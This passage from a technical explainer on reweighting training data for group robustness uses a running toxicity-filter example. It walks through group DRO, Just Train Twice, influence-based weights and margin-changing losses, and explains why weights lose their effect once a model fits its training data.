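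Cell balancing reduces precision more for B than for A. If we apply the formula to each subgroup separately, the effective sample size is 840 out of 1,000 for A and 3,240 out of 9,000 for B. The data on A lose little precision, but half of the objective now depends on them, so the noise in a small sample affects the model's predictions for everyone.

The effective sample size is especially small when label and attribute are strongly correlated. With the weights of De Moura Matos and colleagues and ρ = 0.95, it is 19% of n for two labels and 6% for ten.

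The formula is an imperfect guide to neural networks because it assumes that all examples are equally noisy and describes an average, whereas a trained network is a complicated function of its data. But it takes little compute to evaluate before training, and a result close to the number of features in the last layer is a reasonable warning sign.

### Weights that change during training

Weights based on counts assume that the rarest cells are the ones that need help. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use the model's current losses instead. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss of whichever cell is doing worst:

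min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss in cell g. An equivalent form gives each cell a share q_g of the total weight, where the shares sum to one:

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

The two are the same because the worst choice of q puts everything on the worst cell. Training on this second form alternates between two updates:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η_q L_g), then divide all the shares by their sum.
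2. Take an ordinary gradient step on θ, with the gradient from each example multiplied by the share of its cell.

The step size η_q controls how quickly the shares react. Suppose η_q is 0.1, the four shares start at 25%, and the average losses are 0.9 for toxic comments in A, 0.4 for harmless ones in A, 0.6 for toxic comments in B and 0.1 for harmless ones in B. After one update, the toxic comments in A have 26.0% of the weight. If the losses did not change, they would have 47% after 20 updates, which corresponds to a weight of 15.7 per comment and an effective sample size of only about 1,160. In practice, the loss on these comments should fall as their share grows, and the shares of the other cells then catch up.

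An earlier algorithm switched to the worst cell at every step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so they change the shares gradually. For convex losses, they prove that the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Their method's run time was within 5% of that of ordinary training.

They also add a correction for small cells, which tend to do worse on test data than on training data. Instead of L_g, the algorithm uses

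L_g + C / √n_g

where the developer tunes the constant C. With C = 1, this adds 0.058 to the loss of the 300 toxic comments in A and 0.011 to that of the 8,100 harmless comments in B. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the celebrity photos with hair colour as the label, it added only 1.1 points.

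Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with upsampling all cells equally. Their third dataset, MultiNLI, asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. Worst-group accuracy was:

| | Unweighted | Cells upsampled equally | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

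Plain cell balancing produced most of the improvement on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, it did slightly worse than using no weights, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest cell. That cell has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so balancing counts each one about 23 times.

Group DRO needs a model that doesn't fit its training data perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA until the model fit every example, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. When they stopped early, it was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% without. Once every loss is close to zero, no cell has a clearly higher loss for group DRO to prioritise, and fixed weights run into the same problem.

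Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights can match group DRO if the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is when only the last layer is trained. Such weights may not exist when the whole neural network is trained. In a counterexample with two training points, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first.

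### Weights without full subgroup labels

The methods so far require a subgroup label for every training example, which many datasets lack. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a model's mistakes in place of the missing labels. The developer trains a first model in the usual way, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with a larger weight λ on those examples. This method requires subgroup labels only for a small validation set, which is used for tuning.

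The selected examples need not come from the worst-served cell. Suppose that the first model misses 30% of the toxic training comments in A and 20% of those in B, and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments in each. Of its 710 errors, 405 are harmless comments from B, the largest and best-served cell. With λ = 10, the average weight is 3.7 for toxic comments in A, 2.8 for toxic comments in B and 1.45 for harmless comments in either subgroup. These weights favor toxic comments, especially those in A, but much less precisely than cell weights would. The effective sample size is about 3,350.

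Mislabelled comments are also a concern, because a reasonable model's prediction will often differ from a wrong label, and the method then multiplies that comment's weight by λ. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) identifies overfitting in the first model as another weakness. If that model fits the training data perfectly, it makes no mistakes, so there is nothing to upweight.

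Influence functions offer a more direct way to pick examples. They estimate how the loss on some target set would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. The influence of example i on cell g is

I(i, g) = −∇L_g · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where ∇L_g is the gradient of the cell's average loss, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative influence means that more weight on example i should reduce the loss in cell g. *IFFair* (2025) adds up each example's influence on everyone in a privileged subgroup and on everyone in an unprivileged one, and derives the weights from these totals.

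The method of Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, repeats this calculation many times. They set aside about 10% of the training data and train the whole network on the rest without weights. Then they freeze all but the last layer and fit that layer on the held-out part, starting from equal weights. A small target set with subgroup labels shows which cells have the highest loss. The algorithm gives these cells larger shares γ_g, much as group DRO does, and updates each weight:

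wᵢ ← max(0, wᵢ − β Σ_g γ_g I(i, g))

Here β is a step size. The algorithm rescales the weights to sum to one, refits the last layer and repeats. It then uses a separate labelled validation set to pick the best round, because the weights can overfit the target set. Restricting the method to the last layer keeps H small enough to invert and makes the problem convex, which the influence formula requires.

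Qiao and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Subgroup labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | none | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Cell balancing | training and validation | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |
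| Influence-based | validation | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |

The influence-based weights did about as well as group DRO while using far fewer subgroup labels. On Civil Comments, cell balancing scored highest, but it, group DRO and the influence-based weights were within about two standard deviations of each other. Cell balancing also beat unweighted training on MultiNLI in these experiments, the reverse of what Sagawa and colleagues found.

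The table isn't a controlled comparison. Its group DRO results for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI are identical to those Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019, including the margins of error. Qiao and colleagues label all margins as standard deviations over five random seeds, but Sagawa and colleagues computed theirs from the size of the test set, so the two sets of margins reflect different kinds of noise.

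The learned weights that produced the best models didn't add up to the same total for each cell, and they varied widely within a single cell. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the held-out data, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because the mislabelled examples from rare cells ended up with weights close to zero. Just Train Twice would tend to give such examples more weight. The influence-based method lowers average performance, and it depends on how many rare examples land in the held-out part. If a tenth of the running example were held out, that part would contain about 30 toxic comments from A.

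Some methods with adaptive weights don't target subgroups. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) computes each example's weight from the probability that the model assigns to the given label and the highest probability it assigns to any label. Three parameters, updated on validation batches, determine how much easy, moderate and hard examples count. The main purpose is to cope with wrong labels. The researchers also report better fairness on one dataset of personal incomes, but the formula doesn't refer to subgroups, so a developer can't rely on it to close a particular gap.

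### How much weight is too much

Balancing weights make the training loss an unbiased estimate of the loss on balanced data, but an unbiased estimate can still be a noisy one. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, work out the best compromise for a simple linear regression. Each example has d independent features x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and an outcome

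y = a_g + β · x + ε

The slopes β are the same in both subgroups, and the noise ε has variance σ². Only the intercept differs, with a₁ in the small subgroup and a₀ in the other. The subgroup is not an input to the model, so the model has to use one intercept for everybody.

The small subgroup makes up a share p_train of the training data and p_test of the test data. The developer chooses p, the subgroup's share of the total weight, then gives each subgroup example a weight of p / p_train and every other example a weight of (1 − p) / (1 − p_train).

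With plenty of data, the fitted intercept is about p a₁ + (1 − p) a₀. It is wrong by (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀) for the small subgroup and by p(a₁ − a₀) for the other one. The average squared error from this source is

bias² = [p_test (1 − p)² + (1 − p_test) p²] (a₁ − a₀)²

which is smallest when p = p_test. The model also has to estimate d + 1 coefficients from noisy data. For large n, this adds

variance = σ² [p² / p_train + (1 − p)² / (1 − p_train)] (d + 1) / n

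The bracket equals n / n_eff, so the variance is σ²(d + 1) / n_eff. It is smallest when all the weights are equal, which happens when p = p_train.

The best p minimises the sum. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(a₁ − a₀)² (p − p_test) + σ²(d + 1)(p − p_train) / (n p_train (1 − p_train)) = 0

and therefore

p* = (p_test + η p_train) / (1 + η), with η = σ²(d + 1) / [n (a₁ − a₀)² p_train (1 − p_train)]

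So p* is a weighted average of the test share and the training share, and η determines how far to stay from full balance. η is large when the data are noisy, there are many features or few examples, or the subgroups are nearly alike.

This example uses p_train = 0.1, p_test = 0.5, 100 features, σ² = 1 and a₁ − a₀ = 1. The losses below leave out the noise of 1 that no model can remove.

| | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
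|---|---|---|
| η | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| Best share p* | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Loss without weights (p = 0.1) | 0.511 | 0.420 |
| Loss with full balancing (p = 0.5) | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| Loss with p* | 0.436 | 0.276 |

Full balancing is almost as good as the best choice with 10,000 examples, but worse than no weights with 1,000, even though the test data are balanced. Full balancing and no weights perform equally well at about 1,120 examples. The formula probably understates the problem for small n, because it is a large-sample approximation and balancing 1,000 examples leaves an effective sample size of only 360 for estimating 101 coefficients.

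Pretrained models tend to have more features than this. The base version of BERT produces 768 per text, which would make p* about 0.32 for 10,000 examples if everything else stayed the same. The calculation applies only loosely to fine-tuning, because toxicity detection is classification rather than regression, subgroups differ in more than an intercept, and regularisation reduces the variance. It also minimises the average loss over the test data, which may not suit a developer who cares about the worst cell. In this calculation p* never goes beyond balance, but Stromberg and colleagues argue for weights larger than the class ratio, which the next section discusses.

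### Learning the weights from validation data

For real models, nobody knows σ² or the difference between the subgroups, so Holstege and colleagues estimate good weights from held-out data. They start from the standard weights, fit the last layer on the training part, and measure the loss on a validation part, weighted to match the balanced test distribution. They differentiate this loss with respect to each cell's share, adjust the shares in the direction that reduces it, and refit the last layer. They repeat this 100 or 200 times and keep the shares with the lowest validation loss. The procedure has only one free number per cell, so it is less likely to overfit than a method that fits every parameter to the worst cell.

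They tried this with five existing methods on three datasets, which makes 15 cases, with five runs of each. For weighted loss and for subsetting (with one model or an average of ten), the learned shares minimised the average loss over equally weighted cells. For group DRO and Just Train Twice, they minimised the loss of the worst cell. Worst-group accuracy with the standard weights and then with the learned ones was:

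| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss | 82.6% → 85.4% | 85.7% → 87.0% | 72.1% → 76.1% |
| Subsetting | 81.9% → 85.5% | 87.6% → 83.3% | 73.1% → 74.2% |
| Subsetting, average of ten models | 82.3% → 84.0% | 81.0% → 81.2% | 78.2% → 79.7% |
| Group DRO | 84.3% → 88.5% | 85.3% → 89.7% | 75.7% → 76.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 79.3% → 84.9% | 79.2% → 75.6% | 72.4% → 76.2% |

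On the metric each method optimised, the learned weights gave a statistically significant improvement in 12 of the 15 cases at the 10% level and in eight at the 5% level. Only five of the improvements were larger than one point. All three failures were on CelebA, where Just Train Twice lost 3.7 points and subsetting lost 4.3 points of worst-group accuracy, though subsetting's average accuracy hardly changed. For Just Train Twice, the procedure failed to find better weights even on the validation data.

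The results across datasets fit the theory fairly well. The improvements were largest on Waterbirds, whose smallest cell has 56 training images, compared with 638 examples in the version of MultiNLI used here and 1,387 in CelebA. When Holstege and colleagues shrank CelebA, the benefit for the weighted loss peaked at about 10% of the original data. It was smaller at 5%, probably because the validation set had become too small to choose weights with. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the learned weights, since they tuned the regularisation for the standard weights and reused it for the learned ones.

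A developer with the running example's 10,000 comments would face the small-validation problem. Setting aside a fifth of them leaves 60 toxic comments from A to guide the weights, and only 240 to train on. A cheaper option, which follows from the form of p*, is to tune a single number s between 0 and 1 and give each cell the share

(1 − s) × its share of the data + s × 1/4

At s = 0 the data is unweighted, and at s = 1 the cells are balanced. At s = 0.5, a toxic comment in A has a weight of 4.67 and the effective sample size is about 5,930, more than twice what it is under full balancing. Trying four or five values of s takes minutes if the features are frozen.

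## What weights do to the decision boundary

Weights can move a decision boundary a lot or hardly at all, depending mostly on how easily the model can fit its training data. With plentiful data and a suitable model, weights add a constant to a subgroup's scores, which is equivalent to changing its threshold. If the model can fit every example perfectly, weights affect the path training takes but not the final boundary. Retraining the last layer on a modest dataset falls between these extremes, and equalizing error rates may then require larger weights than those based on class frequencies.

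### Plentiful data and a well-specified model

Take all comments in a subgroup with the same text, and suppose that a share p of them is toxic. Toxic comments have weight w₊ and harmless ones w₋. If the model gives these comments a score s, their average weighted loss is

−w₊ p log s − w₋ (1 − p) log(1 − s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s/(1 − s) = (w₊/w₋) × p/(1 − p), or in logarithms

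log-odds(s) = log-odds(p) + log(w₊/w₋)

where the log-odds of a number s is log(s/(1 − s)). With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn p for every text, weighting therefore adds the same constant to the log-odds of every comment in the subgroup.

A constant shift leaves the order of the comments unchanged. The weighted score is above 0.5 exactly when the unweighted score is above w₋/(w₊ + w₋), so a developer can get the same decisions from the unweighted model by using that threshold. For the running example, the four weighting schemes are equivalent to these thresholds:

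| Weights | Shift in A | Threshold in A | Shift in B | Threshold in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiran and Calders | −1.15 | 0.76 | +0.20 | 0.45 |
| Class balancing | +1.99 | 0.12 | +1.99 | 0.12 |
| Subgroup balancing | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cell balancing | +0.85 | 0.30 | +2.20 | 0.10 |

Cell balancing sets each subgroup's threshold to its own base rate. This is the classical argument for inverse-frequency weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) state in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that such weights are optimal for balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally, when data are unlimited but the set of possible models is limited.

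The effect on the gap depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that the unweighted scores are correct probabilities, and that within each subgroup the log-odds of toxic and harmless comments follow two bell curves of equal width. The base rates and the detection rates of 70% and 80% then determine the curves, and the results are:

| | Toxic found, A | Toxic found, B | False alarms, A | False alarms, B |
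|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 70% | 80% | 8% | 1% |
| Kamiran and Calders | 47% | 82% | 2% | 1% |
| Class balancing | 94% | 93% | 36% | 5% |
| Cell balancing | 83% | 94% | 17% | 6% |
| Unweighted, threshold 0.35 in A only | 80% | 80% | 14% | 1% |

Kamiran and Calders's weights more than triple the gap, and cell balancing leaves it at 11 points. Class balancing closes the gap, but the filter would then remove over a third of the harmless comments about religion. Lowering A's threshold to 0.35 also closes it, with far fewer harmless comments wrongly flagged. On the test set, the filter would catch six more toxic comments in A and wrongly flag about eight more harmless ones. A weight of 1.84 on the toxic comments in A, with every other weight at 1, would have the same effect.

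Adjusting the threshold takes less work, but it requires the subgroup label of each new comment, while weighting requires subgroup labels only in the training data. However, weights can treat the subgroups differently only if the subgroup can be inferred from the input. Otherwise, the shift for a given text is the logarithm of the ratio between the average weight of toxic comments with that text and the average weight of harmless ones, so a weight meant for A also moves scores in B. This is a minor problem in the running example because a mention of religion is visible in the text, but it would be a bigger one if A were defined by the author's age.

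### A model of the wrong shape

Subgroup balancing has no effect in this ideal setting because it gives a subgroup's toxic and harmless comments the same weight. It can matter when no setting of the parameters fits both subgroups. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the simple example of fitting a straight line to points from a curve, where the line has to miss some points and the weights influence which ones.

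Here the weights change the slope as well as the intercept. Suppose that a count of insults predicts a severity rating, with a slope of 1 in A and 3 in B, and that the count has the same mean and spread in both. A least-squares model with one slope for everyone learns

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3

where q is A's share of the total weight. Without weights, q is 0.1 and the slope is 2.8. With subgroup balancing, q is 0.5 and the slope is 2. The squared error in A's slope falls from 3.24 to 1, while the error in B's rises from 0.04 to 1. In a model with several features, changing the slopes also reorders the comments, which no threshold can do. The trade-off disappears if the model can learn a separate slope for each subgroup.

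The developer can easily check whether the weighted model ranks the comments within A better than the unweighted model does. If it doesn't, its advantage probably comes from a shift that a change of threshold could match.

### A model that can fit every example

A large network fine-tuned on 10,000 comments can often classify all of them correctly, including the rare ones. The weights then lose their influence on the final boundary. To see why, let y be +1 for a toxic comment and −1 for a harmless one, and let θ·x be the output of the last layer before it is converted to a probability. A comment's margin is m = y(θ·x), which is positive when the comment is classified correctly, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)).

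1. If some θ classifies every example correctly, doubling θ doubles every margin and lowers every loss. No finite θ minimises the loss, so gradient descent keeps making θ longer.
2. For large margins, the loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)). A weight of 27 is therefore equivalent to subtracting log 27, or 3.3, from the margin.
3. The margin is the length of θ, written r, times the example's distance from the boundary. Subtracting 3.3 from the margin is thus like moving the example closer by 3.3/r, which shrinks towards zero as r grows.
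4. Since e^(−m) falls so quickly, the examples nearest the boundary soon produce almost all of the loss. Gradient descent turns the boundary to increase their distance until it can't increase the smallest distance any further.

The result is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training example. It does not depend on the weights, as long as they are all positive.

A case with two comments makes the numbers concrete. Put a harmless comment at position 0 on a line and a toxic one at position 1, with the boundary at c between them. With the loss e^(−m) and a weight w on the toxic comment, the best boundary for a given r is

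c = 1/2 − log w / (2r)

Cell balancing gives a toxic comment in A 27 times the weight of a harmless one in B. With w = 27, the boundary is at 0.34 when r is 10, at 0.45 when r is 30 and at 0.48 when r is 100. As r grows, the boundary approaches the middle, where it would be without weights.

This takes a long time, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss and r grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a bound for linear models. After t steps, the distance between the model's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

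[log n + D(p*, w) + M] / (γ* log t)

Here γ* is the largest achievable margin, and the weights lie between 1/M and M before rescaling. D(p*, w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights are from p*, each training example's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary. Only the examples nearest that boundary have a positive share. So weights change the speed of training, and concentrating them on the hardest examples should speed it up. Xu and colleagues also treat data that a linear model can only partly separate. The weights then have a lasting effect on the inseparable part, where they act like an intercept.

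*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the result to models that train an intercept at its own learning rate. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extend it to weights that change during training, as in group DRO, provided that each settles at a positive value. For squared loss, they argue that if a linear model has more parameters than examples, every gradient step is a combination of the training inputs, whatever the weights. Only one set of parameters that such steps can reach fits all the examples, so every weighting scheme ends there. They checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a linear model of 784 parameters. Unweighted training, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters.

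For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues extend the proof to very wide neural networks, but these barely change their features during training, unlike a fine-tuned language model. Proofs also commonly assume plain gradient descent, whereas most developers fine-tune with Adam. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam converges to a different kind of maximum-margin solution. The step from w to log w doesn't depend on the optimiser, so I expect the effect of the weights to fade under Adam too.

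### Evidence from neural networks

Inspired by earlier proofs about linear networks, Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. They used 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) with nine random seeds each. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the seeds for each weighting, and on average 82% of the 17 votes agreed on a test image. Among runs with the same weighting and different seeds, 78% agreed. The vote smooths out some randomness, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that extreme weights changed the predictions no more than a new seed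 did. Xu and colleagues later set out to explain these results.

The pattern held with Adam and with 5% of the training labels flipped. It also held for BERT, fine-tuned to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so an ordinary run stops long before the effect of such weights wears off.

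The effect of weights on the boundary depends on how well the model fits the data, as a small repetition of the design shows. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), the two classes form interlocking crescents, which a straight line can't separate. After 10,000 epochs, the weights still affected the boundary of a logistic regression but not that of a small neural network.

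These experiments weighted classes, whereas Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, weighted cells and varied the size of the model. On the CelebA task of recognising blond hair, cell balancing gave the smallest network a worst-cell error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit all the training images had worst-cell errors above 60%, despite lower average error. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-cell error was 26.6% for a model that couldn't fit every training example and 42.4% for models that could.

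A large model can memorise a photo of a blond man by fitting its accidental details, but this requires a longer θ. A model that relies on gender has to memorise only the few exceptions, while one that relies on a noisy but valid signal of hair colour has to memorise some photos from every cell. Gradient descent tends towards the separating boundary with the shortest θ, so the model ends up relying on gender if the exceptions are rare enough. In a linear version of this situation, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the worst-cell error is at least two thirds, with or without weights.

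Subsetting works here because it removes common examples instead of giving them small positive weights, so relying on the valid signal requires less memorisation. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-cell error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The smallest network, trained on all the data with weights, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that removing training images from one class had a lasting effect on predictions that reweighting the loss didn't undo.

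### Regularisation and early stopping

The two-comment example suggests that a developer can preserve the weights' effect by keeping r small. An L2 penalty does this directly by adding λ times the squared length of the parameters to the loss.

Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which stopped the networks from fitting every example. The worst-group accuracies were:

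| | Usual penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, unweighted | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, unweighted | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% |

The penalty helped only when combined with group DRO. A penalised network has to misclassify some training examples, and without weights most of those come from the rare cells. On Waterbirds, group DRO also did 17 points better than training without weights under the usual penalty, when both networks fitted the training data perfectly, so the effect of the weights doesn't always disappear completely in practice.

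A strong penalty isn't a general solution, since it didn't improve BERT on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the effect of weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. This fits the theory, because dropout doesn't penalise long parameter vectors. They also complain, fairly, that the penalty makes the effect of a weight depend on λ. In the two-comment example, a weight of 27 moves the boundary by 0.16 if the penalty holds r at 10 and by 0.05 if it holds r at 30, so the developer has to tune both the weight and λ.

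Zhai and colleagues add that a penalty has almost no effect unless it is strong enough to worsen the fit. If a wide network still reaches a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of the unweighted, unpenalised network by at most about √ε. In their six-image experiment, the three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1 but different ones with a penalty of 10.

Early stopping also keeps r small, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe what weights do early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it improved on all the digits at the same time and had learned most of the distinctions by step 70.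 Its test accuracy on the rare digits also rose much sooner.

They reproduce this in a simplified model with squared loss, which treats every example's features as free parameters. The time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the table of labels, and a distinction between classes with R times as many examples is √R times as strong. The last distinction therefore takes longer than the first by a proportion of

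Without weights, the value is √R − 1. With weights of one over the square root of class frequency, it is √2 × √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1.

For R = 10, this is 216% longer without weights and 13% longer with them. The weighted figure stays below 42% however large R gets. The model covers training data and classes, so it is little help in predicting how well a classifier does on new comments from a rare subgroup. But it explains why weights can help in short training runs that end long before the maximum margin matters.

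Stopping early also has a drawback, because the developer has to choose when to stop, which determines how strongly the weights act. Zhai and colleagues doubt that it helps much outside easy benchmarks. That seems too pessimistic for toxicity data, given how much cell balancing helped the worst group on Civil Comments in Qiao and colleagues' experiments.

### Losses that change the margin

Another approach is to change the loss so that the effect of weighting lasts even if the model fits all the training data. *Logit adjustment* adds a constant to the model's output for each class, based on how frequent the class is, so that examples from rare classes need a larger margin. For two classes, the loss on an example becomes approximately e^(−(m − τ)), which equals e^τ times e^(−m). The constant therefore acts as a weight, and its effect fades in the same way. *Vector scaling*, from *Label-Imbalanced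 and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021), combines such a constant with a factor that multiplies the margin, and has a version for subgroups. Zhai and colleagues explain that only the multiplying factor affects the final boundary.

*Importance tempering* uses the factor alone. Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, replace the loss on an example in cell g with

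e^(−f_g m)

where f_g is smaller for rarer cells. They prove that, for a broad class of networks, training then tends towards a boundary (strictly, a stationary point of the margin problem) at which each cell has a margin of at least 1/f_g. For rare classes, their error bound suggests an f_g proportional to √n_g. In the running example, this rule would give a toxic comment in A a margin √27 = 5.2 times that of a harmless comment in B.

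*Polynomially tailed losses* keep ordinary weights but replace the exponential tail. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), the loss falls like 1/m^α for large margins m. Since w/m^α = 1/(m / w^(1/α))^α, weighting an example by w is equivalent to dividing its margin by w^(1/α), an effect that doesn't become negligible as r grows.

The table compares where the boundary falls in the two-comment example. The unweighted result is 0.5, and a smaller number means more room around the toxic comment. Tempering uses f = 1/√27 for the toxic comment, and the polynomial loss uses α = 1.

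| | r = 10 | r = 30 | r = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential loss, weight 27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Tempering | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Polynomial loss, weight 27 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Tempering takes effect slowly. At r = 5, the tempered boundary is at 0.44, while the weighted one is at 0.17. This may be why, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis note, weights can improve other losses for imbalanced data, since weights act mainly at the start of training.

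Lu and colleagues compared tempering with ordinary weights. On CIFAR-10 with five classes cut to a hundredth of the size of the others, worst-class accuracy was 21.5% without weights, 33.2% with weights and 57.2% with tempering. When the five classes were cut to only a tenth, weights were nearly as good as tempering (71.3% against 72.7%). Worst-group accuracy was 82.1% with weights and 89.1% with tempering on CelebA, and 64.8% and 75.9% on MultiNLI. Group DRO did about as well as tempering on both. Tempering also reversed the effect of model size on CelebA. The best network had a width of 20 with weights and 100 with tempering, the largest width they tried.

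The best ratio between the minority's margin and the majority's is still uncertain. The square-root rule worked best for rare classes, but Lu and colleagues find that with a misleading attribute the best ratio also depends on how informative and how easy to learn the valid features are, so they recommend tuning it. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, simulated 200 examples, ten in the minority group, with 100,000 features. The worst-group error kept falling until the minority's margin was about 19 times the majority's, which is the full ratio of the group sizes rather than its square root. Beyond that, the majority became the worst group. They also prove that a larger minority margin lowers average accuracy, so margins involve the same kind of trade-off as weights.

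### Between the extremes: retraining the last layer

A developer who freezes the features and retrains only the last layer often has more examples than features, but not vastly more. The model can't fit everything, so weights have a lasting effect, but the data are too scarce for the formula log(w₊/w₋) to hold exactly. Stromberg and colleagues analyse this case for two classes. Each class has normally distributed features with the same spread in every direction, the loss is squared error, and both the number of features d and the number of examples n are large, with a ratio δ = d/n below 1. If the rare class makes up a share π₊ of the data and the common class π₋, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

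ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) × δ / (2π₊ − δ)

With unlimited data, δ is 0 and ρ is the class ratio π₋/π₊. With a 20% minority, the class ratio is 4, and the formula gives:

| δ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-error weight | 4 | 4.4 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 61 |

The formula no longer holds once δ reaches 0.4, twice the minority's share. At or above that value, no finite weight equalises the errors, and the rare class always has the higher error.

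Some of the extra weight is lost because a fitted model matches its own training examples more closely than new ones, especially examples with a large weight. At δ = 0.2 and a weight of 7, the equations behind the formula give an average residual (target minus output) that is half as large on a rare training example as on a new one. For a common example, it is seven eighths as large. An example's influence on the fit is its weight times its residual, so the weight of 7 acts like 3.5 and the weight of 1 like 0.875. The ratio of these effective weights is 4, exactly the class ratio.

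The breakdown happens for a similar reason. At equal error rates, each class determines half of the d coefficients, and a class can't determine more coefficients than it has examples. The rare class therefore needs more than d/2 examples.

Equal errors aren't necessarily low errors. Stromberg and colleagues illustrate the formula with class centres four standard deviations apart, and describe the weight of 7 as strongly outperforming the class ratio. Solving their equations for this case gives a more modest picture:

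| Weight on the rare class | Error, rare class | Error, common class | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| 2.5 | 6.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 6.7% | 6.2% |

Raising the weight from 4 to 7 lowers the worst error by only about 0.1 points and raises the common class's error by 1.4 points. Beyond 7, even the rare class does slightly worse, because larger weights add noise to the whole model.

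Scarce data call for larger weights here but smaller ones in Holstege and colleagues' analysis, where the best share p* lies between no weights and full balance. Both conclusions involve the number of features per example, but Holstege and colleagues minimise the average loss, while Stromberg and colleagues minimise the error of the worse class. The table shows that this choice changes the best weight. The average error is lowest at a weight of about 2.5, well below the class ratio, and the worst-class error is lowest near 7. The settings also differ, since one is a regression in which two subgroups have different intercepts and the other is a classification with two classes, but the developer's objective probably matters more.

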